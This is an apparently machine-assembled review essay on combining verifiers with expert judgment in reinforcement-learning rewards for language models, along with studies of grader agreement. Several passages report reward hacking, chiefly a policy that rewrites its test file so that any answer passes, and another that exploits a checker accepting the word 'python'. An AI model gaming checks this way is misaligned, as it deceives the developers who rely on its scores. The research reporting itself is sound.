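A reward that copies experts' verdicts also copies the standards behind them, which may differ from the standards the experts think they apply. Tomas, Whitt and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics*, looked for such a gap in 3,436 exam essays from a science department at a British university. Markers gave each essay an overall percentage, as usual, and also rated it on seven criteria. The researchers then used a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the overall marks from the ratings. They treated each criterion's relative contribution to the predictions as its implied weight. Separately, three lecturers on the team that designed the rubric had stated how much each criterion should count, based partly on interviews with five markers.

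| Criterion | Year 2, stated | Year 2, implied | Year 3, stated | Year 3, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical reflection | 25% | 13% | 30% | 15% |
| Development of the argument | 25% | 19% | 30% | 16% |
| Explanation of concepts | 25% | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| Relevance and range of literature | 20% | 27% | 15% | 27% |
| Citations in the text | 5% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Sentence and paragraph structure | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
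| Scientific language | 0% | 6% | 0% | 6% |

The lecturers expected the first two criteria, which together represent critical thinking, to count for 60% in the third year, but their implied weight was only 31%. They also expected critical thinking to matter more in the third year than in the second, but its implied weight hardly changed. Tomas and colleagues also conclude from earlier research that claims for the validity of holistic marking remain largely unsubstantiated. The main objection to letting expert judgment govern training is that even the people responsible for an overall mark may not know what it rewards.

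A defender of Sadler could reply that the lecturers' stated weights are weak evidence about the markers. Fourteen people marked the second-year essays and 29 the third-year ones, and nobody asked all of them for their weights. Even if they had given the same answers as the lecturers, those answers might not describe how they marked, because people can explain badly a skill they perform well, as Polanyi's cyclist shows.

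The implied weights are also questionable. As Tomas and colleagues acknowledge, their method gives more weight to criteria that separate essays across the whole range of marks. Critical reflection might decide whether a good essay is excellent but still get a low weight because it does little to distinguish weaker essays from one another. Several criteria were closely related, with five correlations above 0.7 in each year, so the algorithm could have attributed one criterion's influence to another. Because the markers rated the criteria while deciding the overall mark, they may have adjusted some ratings to fit it, as Sadler says teachers often do.

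These replies weaken the objection but don't show that the marks were right. The study had no independent measure of the essays' quality, and, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people without skill are even less likely to know where their judgments come from. A policy trained on these marks might learn to cite a wide range of literature before it learned to argue well, and the lecturers could easily miss the reason. The department eventually replaced its overall marks with a formula, which the markers trusted because it drew on the weights implied by their own marking.

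## The case for giving each a part in the reward

A test suite can show that a patch works, but not which of two working patches will be easier to maintain. A maintainer can judge that, but can't check hundreds of cases by eye. The third view therefore uses the verifier for what it can check and human standards to rank the outputs that pass. In the jsonschema example, the maintainers' standard would decide between the two ways of printing a long warning.

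Human standards can enter the reward through a rubric that experts approved, a model trained on their ratings, or examples of human work. In each case, the developer has to combine the resulting score with the verifier's score, and the formula greatly affects what the policy learns.

### Weighted sums

The simplest formula adds the scores:

$$r = w\,v + (1-w)\,q$$

The combined reward is $wv + (1 - w)q$, where $v$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if not, $q$ is its quality from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight of the check. Suppose patch A passes its tests but has a quality of 0.3, while patch B fails its tests but has a quality of 0.9. If $w$ is 0.3, A gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 and B gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. In a GRPO group of these two patches, A's advantage is about −1 and B's is about 1, so training makes B more likely even though it fails its tests.

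A larger weight on the tests would fix this. A wins once $w$ is above 0.375, and above 0.5 no failing patch can beat a passing one. But the sum still rewards quality in patches that fail. When every attempt at a hard task fails, their rewards differ only by quality, so the policy learns to write more attractive patches that don't work.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes a similar failure in a model that answered questions by searching for information. The reward was a score for overlap with the correct answer plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excess searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A program computed all five parts, so this is evidence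 about adding rewards together, not about human standards.

Lowering the weight of the easier reward may not help. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. With a larger model, halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. The change was clear only when they cut the weight to a quarter of its original value.

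### Gates and bands

A gate multiplies the scores instead:

$$r = v\,q$$

Patch A now gets 0.3 and patch B gets 0, so the advantages switch signs. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this rule, changes to the length weight had steadier effects in the intended direction.

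Verma kept the reward for the answer itself and multiplied the other four parts by a gate that rises gradually from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.73 for a fully correct one. The hacking stopped, and a run without the gate did worse. However, these are one practitioner's runs on one system, and two evaluations of the final model measured different accuracies (30.8% and 23.1%).

A strict gate gives the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving passing and failing answers separate bands of reward. A checker first sorts the answers to a mathematics problem into passing and failing. A reward model, which scores solutions on a continuous scale, then ranks the answers within each group. In the narrowest version, failing answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing answers between 0.95 and 1.05. A failing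 answer always receives less than a passing one, but the policy can still learn from the differences among failing answers when none pass.

On 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, a model trained this way scored 73.2%, compared with 61.0% for training on the checker alone and 57.2% for the reward model alone. Weighted sums of the two scored between 60.2% and 61.4% with checker weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Without a separate step that emphasized harder problems, the bands still reached 69.4%. *VeriGate* (2026), which scores individual steps of reasoning, also found that a gate worked better than adding the verifier's result at a fixed weight.

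Tao and colleagues found that ranking the failing answers helped more than ranking the passing ones. This counts against the simplest version of the third view, in which quality matters only after an output has passed.

### Learning the human standard from examples

A developer can replace expert scores with a second model, called a discriminator, that is trained to tell human work from the policy's work. The policy gets a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its output as human. *AMP* (2021) used this idea to animate simulated characters. One reward measured whether the character completed a task, such as reaching a target, and a discriminator trained on recorded motion measured whether it moved naturally. The total reward was a weighted sum of the two.

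Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, apply the idea to language models but replace the sum with a gate. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), needs a verifier and a set of prompts with example answers. It repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the verifier checks them.
2. A filter keeps the features that the developer wants to compare. For bug fixes, it removes the model's reasoning and keeps the code. For stories, a language model writes a short description of the plot, characters and style.
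3. The discriminator reads the result and estimates the probability, $D$, that the answer came from the examples.
4. An answer that passes the check earns $D$, and one that fails earns 0. GRPO updates the policy with these rewards.
5. The discriminator trains on the examples and on the policy's passing answers, so it keeps learning as the policy changes.

The last step is what distinguishes VARL from a fixed rubric. For a feature $z$ that appears with probability $\rho(z)$ in human work and $\pi(z)$ in the policy's work, a perfect discriminator would give

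$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do, and tone is the only feature. An ominous story then gets a reward of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, and any other story gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. This reward pushes the policy to write fewer ominous stories until they make up 10% of its output, when both kinds get 0.5. A rubric with a point for atmosphere would keep rewarding ominous stories however many the policy wrote.

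Training two models against each other is often unstable. Damani and colleagues first train the discriminator alone for 20 steps, mix older outputs into its training data so that it can still detect earlier tricks, and pause its training whenever its accuracy reaches 80%. These measures reduce the instability but do not eliminate it.

### How VARL compares with RLVR

The first test used 22,000 buggy Python programs with human fixes. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%. RLVR reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the examples, made small edits that often didn't work.

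One program stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and also used the wrong symbol for powers. The fine-tuned model corrected only the symbol. The RLVR model wrote a different program, which was also wrong. The VARL model corrected both mistakes and left the rest almost unchanged.

For stories, the researchers used 25,000 Reddit writing prompts with popular human responses. No program can check a story, so Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a Google model, served as the verifier by comparing each story with a human one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR did slightly better, but more than half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of its stories were also overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods.

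The third test used a deliberately flawed verifier. The policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it also returned the file containing the test and could change that file to accept any answer. With VARL, the policy's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated in 1% of answers. With RLVR, it cheated in over 96%, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The VARL policy also began to cheat around step 30, but then stopped. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as the policy's output and the reward fell.

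Multiplication mattered here for the opposite reason than in the patch example. A cheating answer passes the altered test, so adding the two scores still gives it a reward of about 1 even if the discriminator scores it near 0, while multiplying them gives it almost no reward. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying gave similar results.

No person judged quality in any of these tests. For bug fixes, the measure was the number of tokens changed, which is very different from a maintainer's opinion. For stories, GPT-5.5 both chose the winners and labeled the tone and style. The examples in the third test came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so that test shows the value of good examples but not of examples from people.

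Some evidence from human experts suggests that learning from examples can improve writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) asked people with graduate training in writing to compare passages by human writers and AI models. These experts switched to preferring the AI passages after a model was fine-tuned on an author's books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar reversal and credits fine-tuning with removing the quirks of AI prose. Neither result involved a verifier or a discriminator.

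### When the verifier rejects good work

If patch B failed only because its author chose a different function name from the one in the tests, a gate would still give it no reward. Such errors can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. They also describe a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest. A gate that relied on this verifier would discard correct answers most often on the hardest problems, where they are already rarest.

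One reply is that training can tolerate many errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of training without errors, though given the uncertainty, the true loss could be nearly 3 points. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so on average the training signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its size.

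But those errors were random and changed each time the model was given a problem. A test suite that accepts only one function name makes the same error every time, and the policy learns to use that name. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small model that predicted their results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. With a larger model, it fell to 0.871.

Bands offer a partial remedy, because a correct answer that the checker rejects can still rank above other rejected answers. Tao and colleagues tried this on training problems whose answers the checker often misjudged. On four standard test sets, training on the checker alone reached 47.4%, on the reward model alone 55.1%, and on the bands 56.8%. The bands recovered most of what the checker had lost, but scored only 1.7 points higher than the reward model alone. A developer with a checker this poor would do better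 to repair it than to add bands.

### Resemblance to human work as a proxy

A discriminator measures whether work looks human, not whether it is good. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Better features solved that problem, but someone had to choose them, much as someone has to choose the criteria in a rubric.

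The more serious problem is that good work can look unlike anything people do. DeepMind estimated that a human player would choose AlphaGo's move 37 about once in 10,000 times. If a policy chose such a move once in 100 times, a perfect discriminator would score it 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.01, even if the move always won.

Defenders can answer that the developer chooses both when to reward resemblance and which examples to use. Rewarding resemblance makes little sense in Go but much more in bug fixing, where other people have to read the result. Patches that maintainers merged and still liked a year later would reflect expert standards better than a random sample of human code. Matching examples can mean copying their faults, although in the third test VARL's policy cheated far less often than o4-mini, which had cheated in 10% of the examples.

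### Weights that remain

Damani and colleagues say a gate has the advantage of needing no weight to balance correctness against quality, and that it makes correctness the primary objective. The second claim is true when comparing one passing output with one failing output, but not always when comparing two ways of working. Suppose a cautious style of patch passes 90% of the time with a quality of 0.3, and an elegant style passes 40% of the time with a quality of 0.9. The average reward under the gate is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the cautious style and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the elegant style, so the gate favors the style that fails more often.

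Narrow bands reverse this. If a failing patch earns about 0, a low-quality pass 0.95 and a high-quality pass 1.05, the cautious style averages 0.86 and the elegant style 0.42. So the width of the bands acts as a weight, and Tao and colleagues had to tune it, using 0.05 where the checker was reliable and 0.1 where it wasn't. Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter is little help when the two scores conflict, as length and correctness did.

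## Do experts agree with one another enough to set a standard?

A reward can copy expert judgment only if experts give much the same verdict on the same work. If two maintainers disagree about a patch, no verifier can match both. Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement for more than a century, at first among teachers marking the same student papers.

### A century of marking studies

In studies published in 1912 and 1913, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had teachers mark identical papers out of 100. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) reviews the results. The 142 English teachers gave one paper marks from 60 to 97 and another from 50 to 97, and marks in history varied even more. Starch and Elliott blamed the variation on the examiners and the grading process rather than the subject. In 2011, Brimi repeated the English study with teachers specially trained to assess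 writing, and their marks ranged from 50 to 93.

A range reflects only the two most extreme markers, so correlations are more informative. In 1961 Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers from several professions to grade 300 texts without giving them any criteria. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) report in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* that the average correlation between readers was 0.22 for business executives and 0.41 for English teachers. Every text received at least five different grades. The readers fell into five types, depending on whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording, so some of their disagreement was about what makes writing good.

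Markers also disagree with themselves. In 1930 Eells reported on 61 teachers who had marked the same history and geography work twice, 11 weeks apart. On one assignment 90% gave the same mark both times, but on the others usually around 25% did. The estimated reliability was between 0.25 and 0.51, which Eells called "little better than sheer guesses."

Jönsson and Balan list several objections to these studies. Starch and Elliott's tasks would be considered poor today, and markers in such studies did not always have criteria. They also graded a stranger's work once, whereas a teacher gets to know a student's work over months. The last objection matters less for AI, because an expert who grades a model's answer usually knows nothing about how the model produced it. Criteria alone don't solve the problem. A 2007 review that Jönsson and Balan cite found that most assessments with rubrics fell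 short of acceptable reliability. How teachers apply the criteria also matters. In their own small experiment, agreement on final grades was 66% among teachers who had first graded each assignment separately and 46% among those who judged all the work at once.

### Agreement on model outputs

Some studies ask experts whether a model's answer meets a single criterion. *HealthBench* (OpenAI, 2025) includes 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed where the physicians differ. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version with its own physicians. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of experts in law or finance check model responses to 101 tasks. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) had three experts check the reports, spreadsheets and other files that AI agents produced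 for 50 professional tasks.

Other studies ask experts for an overall verdict. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare work by models and by human professionals in 44 occupations. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better research report in each of 5,651 pairs. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) had two experts score about 75 "skills," which are add-ons for AI agents that do medical research.

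| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Single criteria | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Single criteria | 75.6%; kappa 0.51 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Single criteria | Kappa 0.59 |
| Singh and colleagues | Single criteria that state the expected result | 99.8% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Overall preference | 70.8% |
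| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Overall preference | 71.4%; kappa 0.43 |
| *MedSkillAudit* | Overall score | Reliability of one expert 0.30 |

The percentages overstate how well experts agree because they include agreement by chance. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench criteria as met, and two people who marked criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The 77.5% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36. In GDPval, a verdict is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so two experts who picked winners by tossing a coin would score 50% on average.

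Kappa can also make agreement look too low. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed on whether an answer was free of hallucinations (invented facts) for 74% of answers, yet kappa was negative. Nearly all the answers passed, so chance alone would have produced high agreement. Measured with a coefficient less sensitive to this problem, the same reviewers' agreement was 0.83 on whether an answer had an appropriate scope but only 0.29 on whether it was publishable. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, but this is a rare direct comparison of agreement on a single criterion with agreement on an overall verdict.

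However, asking about one criterion at a time is not enough to produce agreement, as the HealthBench physicians show. The criteria in MKA work better because they state the expected value or property, so the expert mostly checks whether it is there. Singh and colleagues also left out low-weight criteria and some easy passes. When criteria are this specific, experts disagree earlier, when deciding what the right answer must contain. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items and differed by 3.6 items on average. Experts find it easier to approve a list than to produce the same one. In PRBench, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria others wrote.

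Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagree and found that differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The rate was only 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Developers could therefore remove some disagreement by writing fuller prompts, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

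Most of the remaining disagreement is unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of it reflects lasting differences of opinion and how much comes from grades that would change on another day. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### How noisy experts limit measured agreement

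Suppose an expert's score is the sum of a stable judgment and a random error. The error makes the scores vary more but has no relation to the verifier's scores, so it lowers the correlation between the two. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_v R_e}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation there would be between verifier and expert scores if neither contained random error. $R_v$ and $R_e$ are the reliabilities of the verifier and the expert, meaning the share of the variation in each one's scores that is not random error. If the verifier's reliability is 0.95 and the expert's is 0.5, the observed correlation is only √(0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69, even when $r_{\text{true}}$ = 1.

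Averaging several experts raises this cap. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ experts, where $R_1$ is the reliability of one:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

At a reliability of 0.5, stable judgment and random error contribute equally to the variation in an expert's scores. Averaging four experts with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so reliability rises to 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. With a verifier reliability of 0.95, the highest possible correlation between the verifier and the averaged scores is √(0.95 × 0.8) = 0.87.

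Less reliable experts need larger panels. With a single-expert reliability of 0.30, as in *MedSkillAudit*, a panel would need ten experts to reach 0.8. That can be expensive, since each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average. Reporting only the reliability of a panel's average can hide the problem. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) describes its experts' ratings as highly reliable, with coefficients from 0.748 to 0.940, but these are for the average of five experts. Applying the formula in reverse gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for one expert, so a developer who hired a single expert based on the published figures would get much noisier scores.

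The same arithmetic complicates a common argument for model judges, that they agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had kappas of about 0.60 with the experts, slightly above the 0.589 among the experts themselves. In a sample of HealthBench judgments that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) analyzed, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on another measure of agreement with physicians, compared with 0.681 among the physicians. GDPval's automated grader had 65.7% agreement with experts, below the 70.8% among experts.

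Two experts who each have a reliability of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, because both make random errors. A verifier with a reliability of 0.95 would have the same correlation with an expert even if its true correlation with the experts' stable judgment were only 0.73. It could therefore agree with an expert as well as another expert does while consistently rewarding some things the experts don't value. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) is appropriately cautious about such a result. Its two model judges had kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with experts, whose kappa with one another was 0.48, and the paper describes this as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it.

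If we treat kappa as a rough estimate of reliability and assume a reliability of 0.95 for GPT-4.1, the cap for PRBench is about 0.75. The observed 0.605 then implies a true correlation of about 0.81. That is high, but noise in the experts' verdicts would not explain all of the disagreement.

Agreement between experts is therefore a poor estimate of the best score a verifier could get. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and concludes that its own method, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But suppose one report in every pair is better, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time, close to the study's figure. A perfect judge would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts about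 92% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real pairs differ in difficulty and some may have no better report. Still, the method could have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

### Comparative judgment

Choosing the better of two works may be easier than giving either one a mark. In comparative judgment, experts make many such choices, and a statistical model places every work on one scale. Under the common Bradley-Terry model, the probability that work $A$ beats work $B$ depends only on the distance between their positions, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

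$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Two works at the same position each win half the time against each other, and a work one unit ahead of another wins 73% of the time. A computer finds the positions that best fit all the results.

Bouwer and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that every evaluation is already a comparison, either with other work or with a standard in the marker's head. Comparison also removes differences in strictness, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can pick the same winner. This advantage would be small for the HealthBench physicians, who differed little in strictness. It could be larger among teachers, since Jönsson and Balan cite a study in which differences between teachers accounted for 40% of the variation in their assessments. GRPO also removes differences in strictness if one expert marks every attempt in a group,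 because it uses only the differences between marks within the group.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, includes JudgmentBench, a study that used model answers deliberately written at three levels of quality. The survey lists a rank correlation of 0.91 for attorneys who compared answers in pairs and 0.15 for attorneys who used rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs (0.38 against 0.20). But this is one study, and answers written to differ in quality are probably easier to rank than the similar attempts a policy makes at one task. GDPval and the research-report study also used comparisons, and their experts still disagreed on almost three in ten comparisons. A single comparison is noisy, and much of the method's reliability comes from combining many of them.

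Studies of comparative judgment usually report scale separation reliability, which is the share of the variation in estimated positions that is not estimation error:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{variance of the estimates} - \text{mean squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimates}}$$

Critics object that this coefficient can be too high when software uses earlier results to choose the next pairs. To save effort, such software matches works that have done about equally well so far. If the judges were tossing coins, lucky winners would meet other lucky winners and losers would meet losers, so the top and bottom works would rarely be compared directly. The model would have to estimate the distance between them from a chain of intermediate results, and each lucky win would add to that distance. The scale would spread out and the coefficient would rise even though the choices were random.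 A better test is to split the judges into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices and correlate the two scales, which would give a correlation near zero if the judges were tossing coins.

The number of comparisons is also a problem in training, where every attempt needs a score. Bouwer and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer comparisons, in which raters place each text against five fixed examples of increasing quality, with the average one set at 100 points. Raters who scored schoolchildren's letters this way differed less from one another than raters who gave overall marks or used a 15-item checklist, and the same examples worked for other topics in the same genre. The raters in the first of their two studies were untrained undergraduates, so the result may not apply to experts judging model outputs.

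### Random noise and shared bias

Averaging works only to the extent that experts make different mistakes. A panel may correct for one physician who overlooks a warning sign, but if all the physicians prefer confident answers, the average score will be biased toward those answers, however many physicians join. Neither the Spearman-Brown formula nor scale separation reliability can detect a shared bias, because both count anything the experts share as part of the true score, so a reliability of 0.8 may partly reflect that bias. Jönsson and Balan cite a meta-analysis that found bias in grading against less attractive students and members of certain ethnic groups. A larger panel of markers with the same bias would reproduce it more consistently.

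Panels of models have this problem to a greater degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

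Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of similar accuracy. Kohli estimates that ten people provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task.

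Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also accurate enough. Adding eight other judges, five of them much weaker, raised the number of effective votes to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%.

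High agreement among models can also reflect a standard that experts don't share. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists and models judged whether comments in peer reviews of papers from Nature-family journals were significant. On a chance-corrected scale, the models' agreement with each other was between 0.83 and 0.88, the scientists' was 0.44, and agreement between models and scientists was between 0.43 and 0.55. The models' consistency doesn't show that they are right about which comments matter, though a developer who looked only at reliability would choose them. Averaging several models' judgments would preserve any bias they share.

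Like a verifier's consistent errors, a bias that experts share can do more harm in training than random noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. The policy still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards, although a different model collapsed with 30% reversed. In another experiment they cite, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python." The policy learned to exploit this, and only 0.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. A panel of experts who all like confident prose would make the same kind of mistake as that checker, and adding experts with the same taste would only make the bias easier for the policy to learn.

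## Do checklists and overall ratings measure the same thing?

A test suite differs from a maintainer both in being automated and in checking separate points rather than judging the patch as a whole. In schools and medical training, people score with both checklists and overall ratings, often on the same work, so researchers can study the effect of the scoring format separately from that of automation.

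### Marking essays in parts or as a whole

In the grading experiment by Jönsson and Balan, "analytic" grading meant grading each assignment separately, not scoring separate criteria. The 24 teachers graded 16 English texts, four by each of four 12-year-olds. Thirteen teachers received one assignment at a time during a semester, graded each text, and gave each student a final grade at the end. The other 11 received all the texts at once and gave only final grades. Agreement was 66% in the first group (kappa 0.60) and 46% in the second (kappa 0.41). The difference supports dividing a large body of work into smaller pieces, but it isn't evidence for rubrics. The first group also had months to get to know the texts.

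Most of the disagreement was about where to put the students on a six-level scale. Counting grades one level apart as a match raises agreement to 94% and 90%. Both groups ranked the four students in almost the same order and gave similar reasons for their grades. A consistently strict scorer does no harm under GRPO, which compares a policy's attempts at the same task with each other. But those attempts may be much more alike, and so harder to rank, than four students with different levels of English.

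In 2021 Jönsson and Balan published a larger study with Eva Hartell, in which 74 teachers graded either English or mathematics. Analytic grading again produced more agreement, though the difference was clearer in English, where it was statistically significant. When they explained their grades, teachers in the holistic groups referred to criteria more often, while those in the analytic groups more often cited grade levels without naming any criterion. The analytic graders may have been averaging their earlier grades instead of thinking again about the students' writing, which would make them more consistent but not better judges.

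Studies that changed the scoring scale have not found the same advantage for analytic scoring. In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, four teachers in Tunisia marked 24 essays and agreed more when they used one holistic scale than when they scored several traits. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026), assessors gave each undergraduate essay both a holistic and an analytic score, and the two did not differ significantly. The assessors' experience mattered more, since experienced assessors agreed more closely with the essay's final grade.

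A German study comes closest to comparing a rubric with an overall verdict. Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, collected short persuasive and informative texts from 1,365 eighth graders. One team of seven raters answered 14 yes/no questions about each text, covering points such as grammar, structure and whether it contained the main arguments. Another team gave each text an overall rating on a five-level scale. In separate rounds, they also rated its content, style and language. Raters trained for about 80 hours on each method. These are the typical levels of agreement between two raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

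| Score | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| One yes/no criterion | 0.46 |
| Sum of all 14 criteria | 0.73 |
| Overall rating | 0.69 |

Raters agreed so poorly about vocabulary that the researchers dropped that criterion from their later analyses. But adding up the 14 answers cancels much of the random error, just as averaging several experts' ratings does. A rubric with blockers benefits less from this, because a single wrong answer about a blocker can reduce a good score to zero.

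Schipolowski and Böhme then estimated how closely the two methods would agree if raters made no random errors. For language, the correlation was close to 1 on all four tasks they analyzed. For content and style, the correlations between matching scores were between 0.81 and 1, except for one at 0.63. They concluded that both methods measure the same abilities. However, the students wrote only about 76 to 100 words per task. A text that short has little room for the qualities Sadler thinks a list will miss, and Schipolowski and Böhme leave open whether the result holds for longer essays.

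Even in these short texts, the two methods weighted content and language differently. The overall rating correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with content but only 0.65 to 0.76 with correct language, while the checklist gave five of its 14 points to language. A student with good ideas and poor spelling would therefore tend to do better on the overall rating.

### When one person gives both scores

An examiner who has just filled in a checklist may base the overall rating on it. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic* *Scores*, tested this on 257 papers by American middle school students. Experienced teachers used a six-point scale for the overall score and for six traits. Some gave the overall score first, some scored the traits first, and others gave only one kind of score. These are the average scores for the whole paper and for two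 of the traits:

| Procedure | Overall | Ideas | Conventions (such as spelling and grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score first | 2.77 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Traits first | 3.00 | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| Only one kind of score | 2.79 | 2.88 | 2.90 |

Singer and LeMahieu recommend giving the overall score first, because it then matches the score from teachers who judged only the whole paper. They suggest that teachers are looking for evidence of accomplishment, and that scoring six traits gives them more chances to find it. The conventions trait would be an exception, because teachers score it mainly by noticing errors.

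This explanation doesn't fit all the numbers. Teachers who scored only the traits had the same chances to find good qualities, yet their average score for the "ideas" trait was 2.88, compared with 3.22 from teachers who scored the traits before giving an overall rating. Only six teachers worked in that order, and they may have been more lenient.

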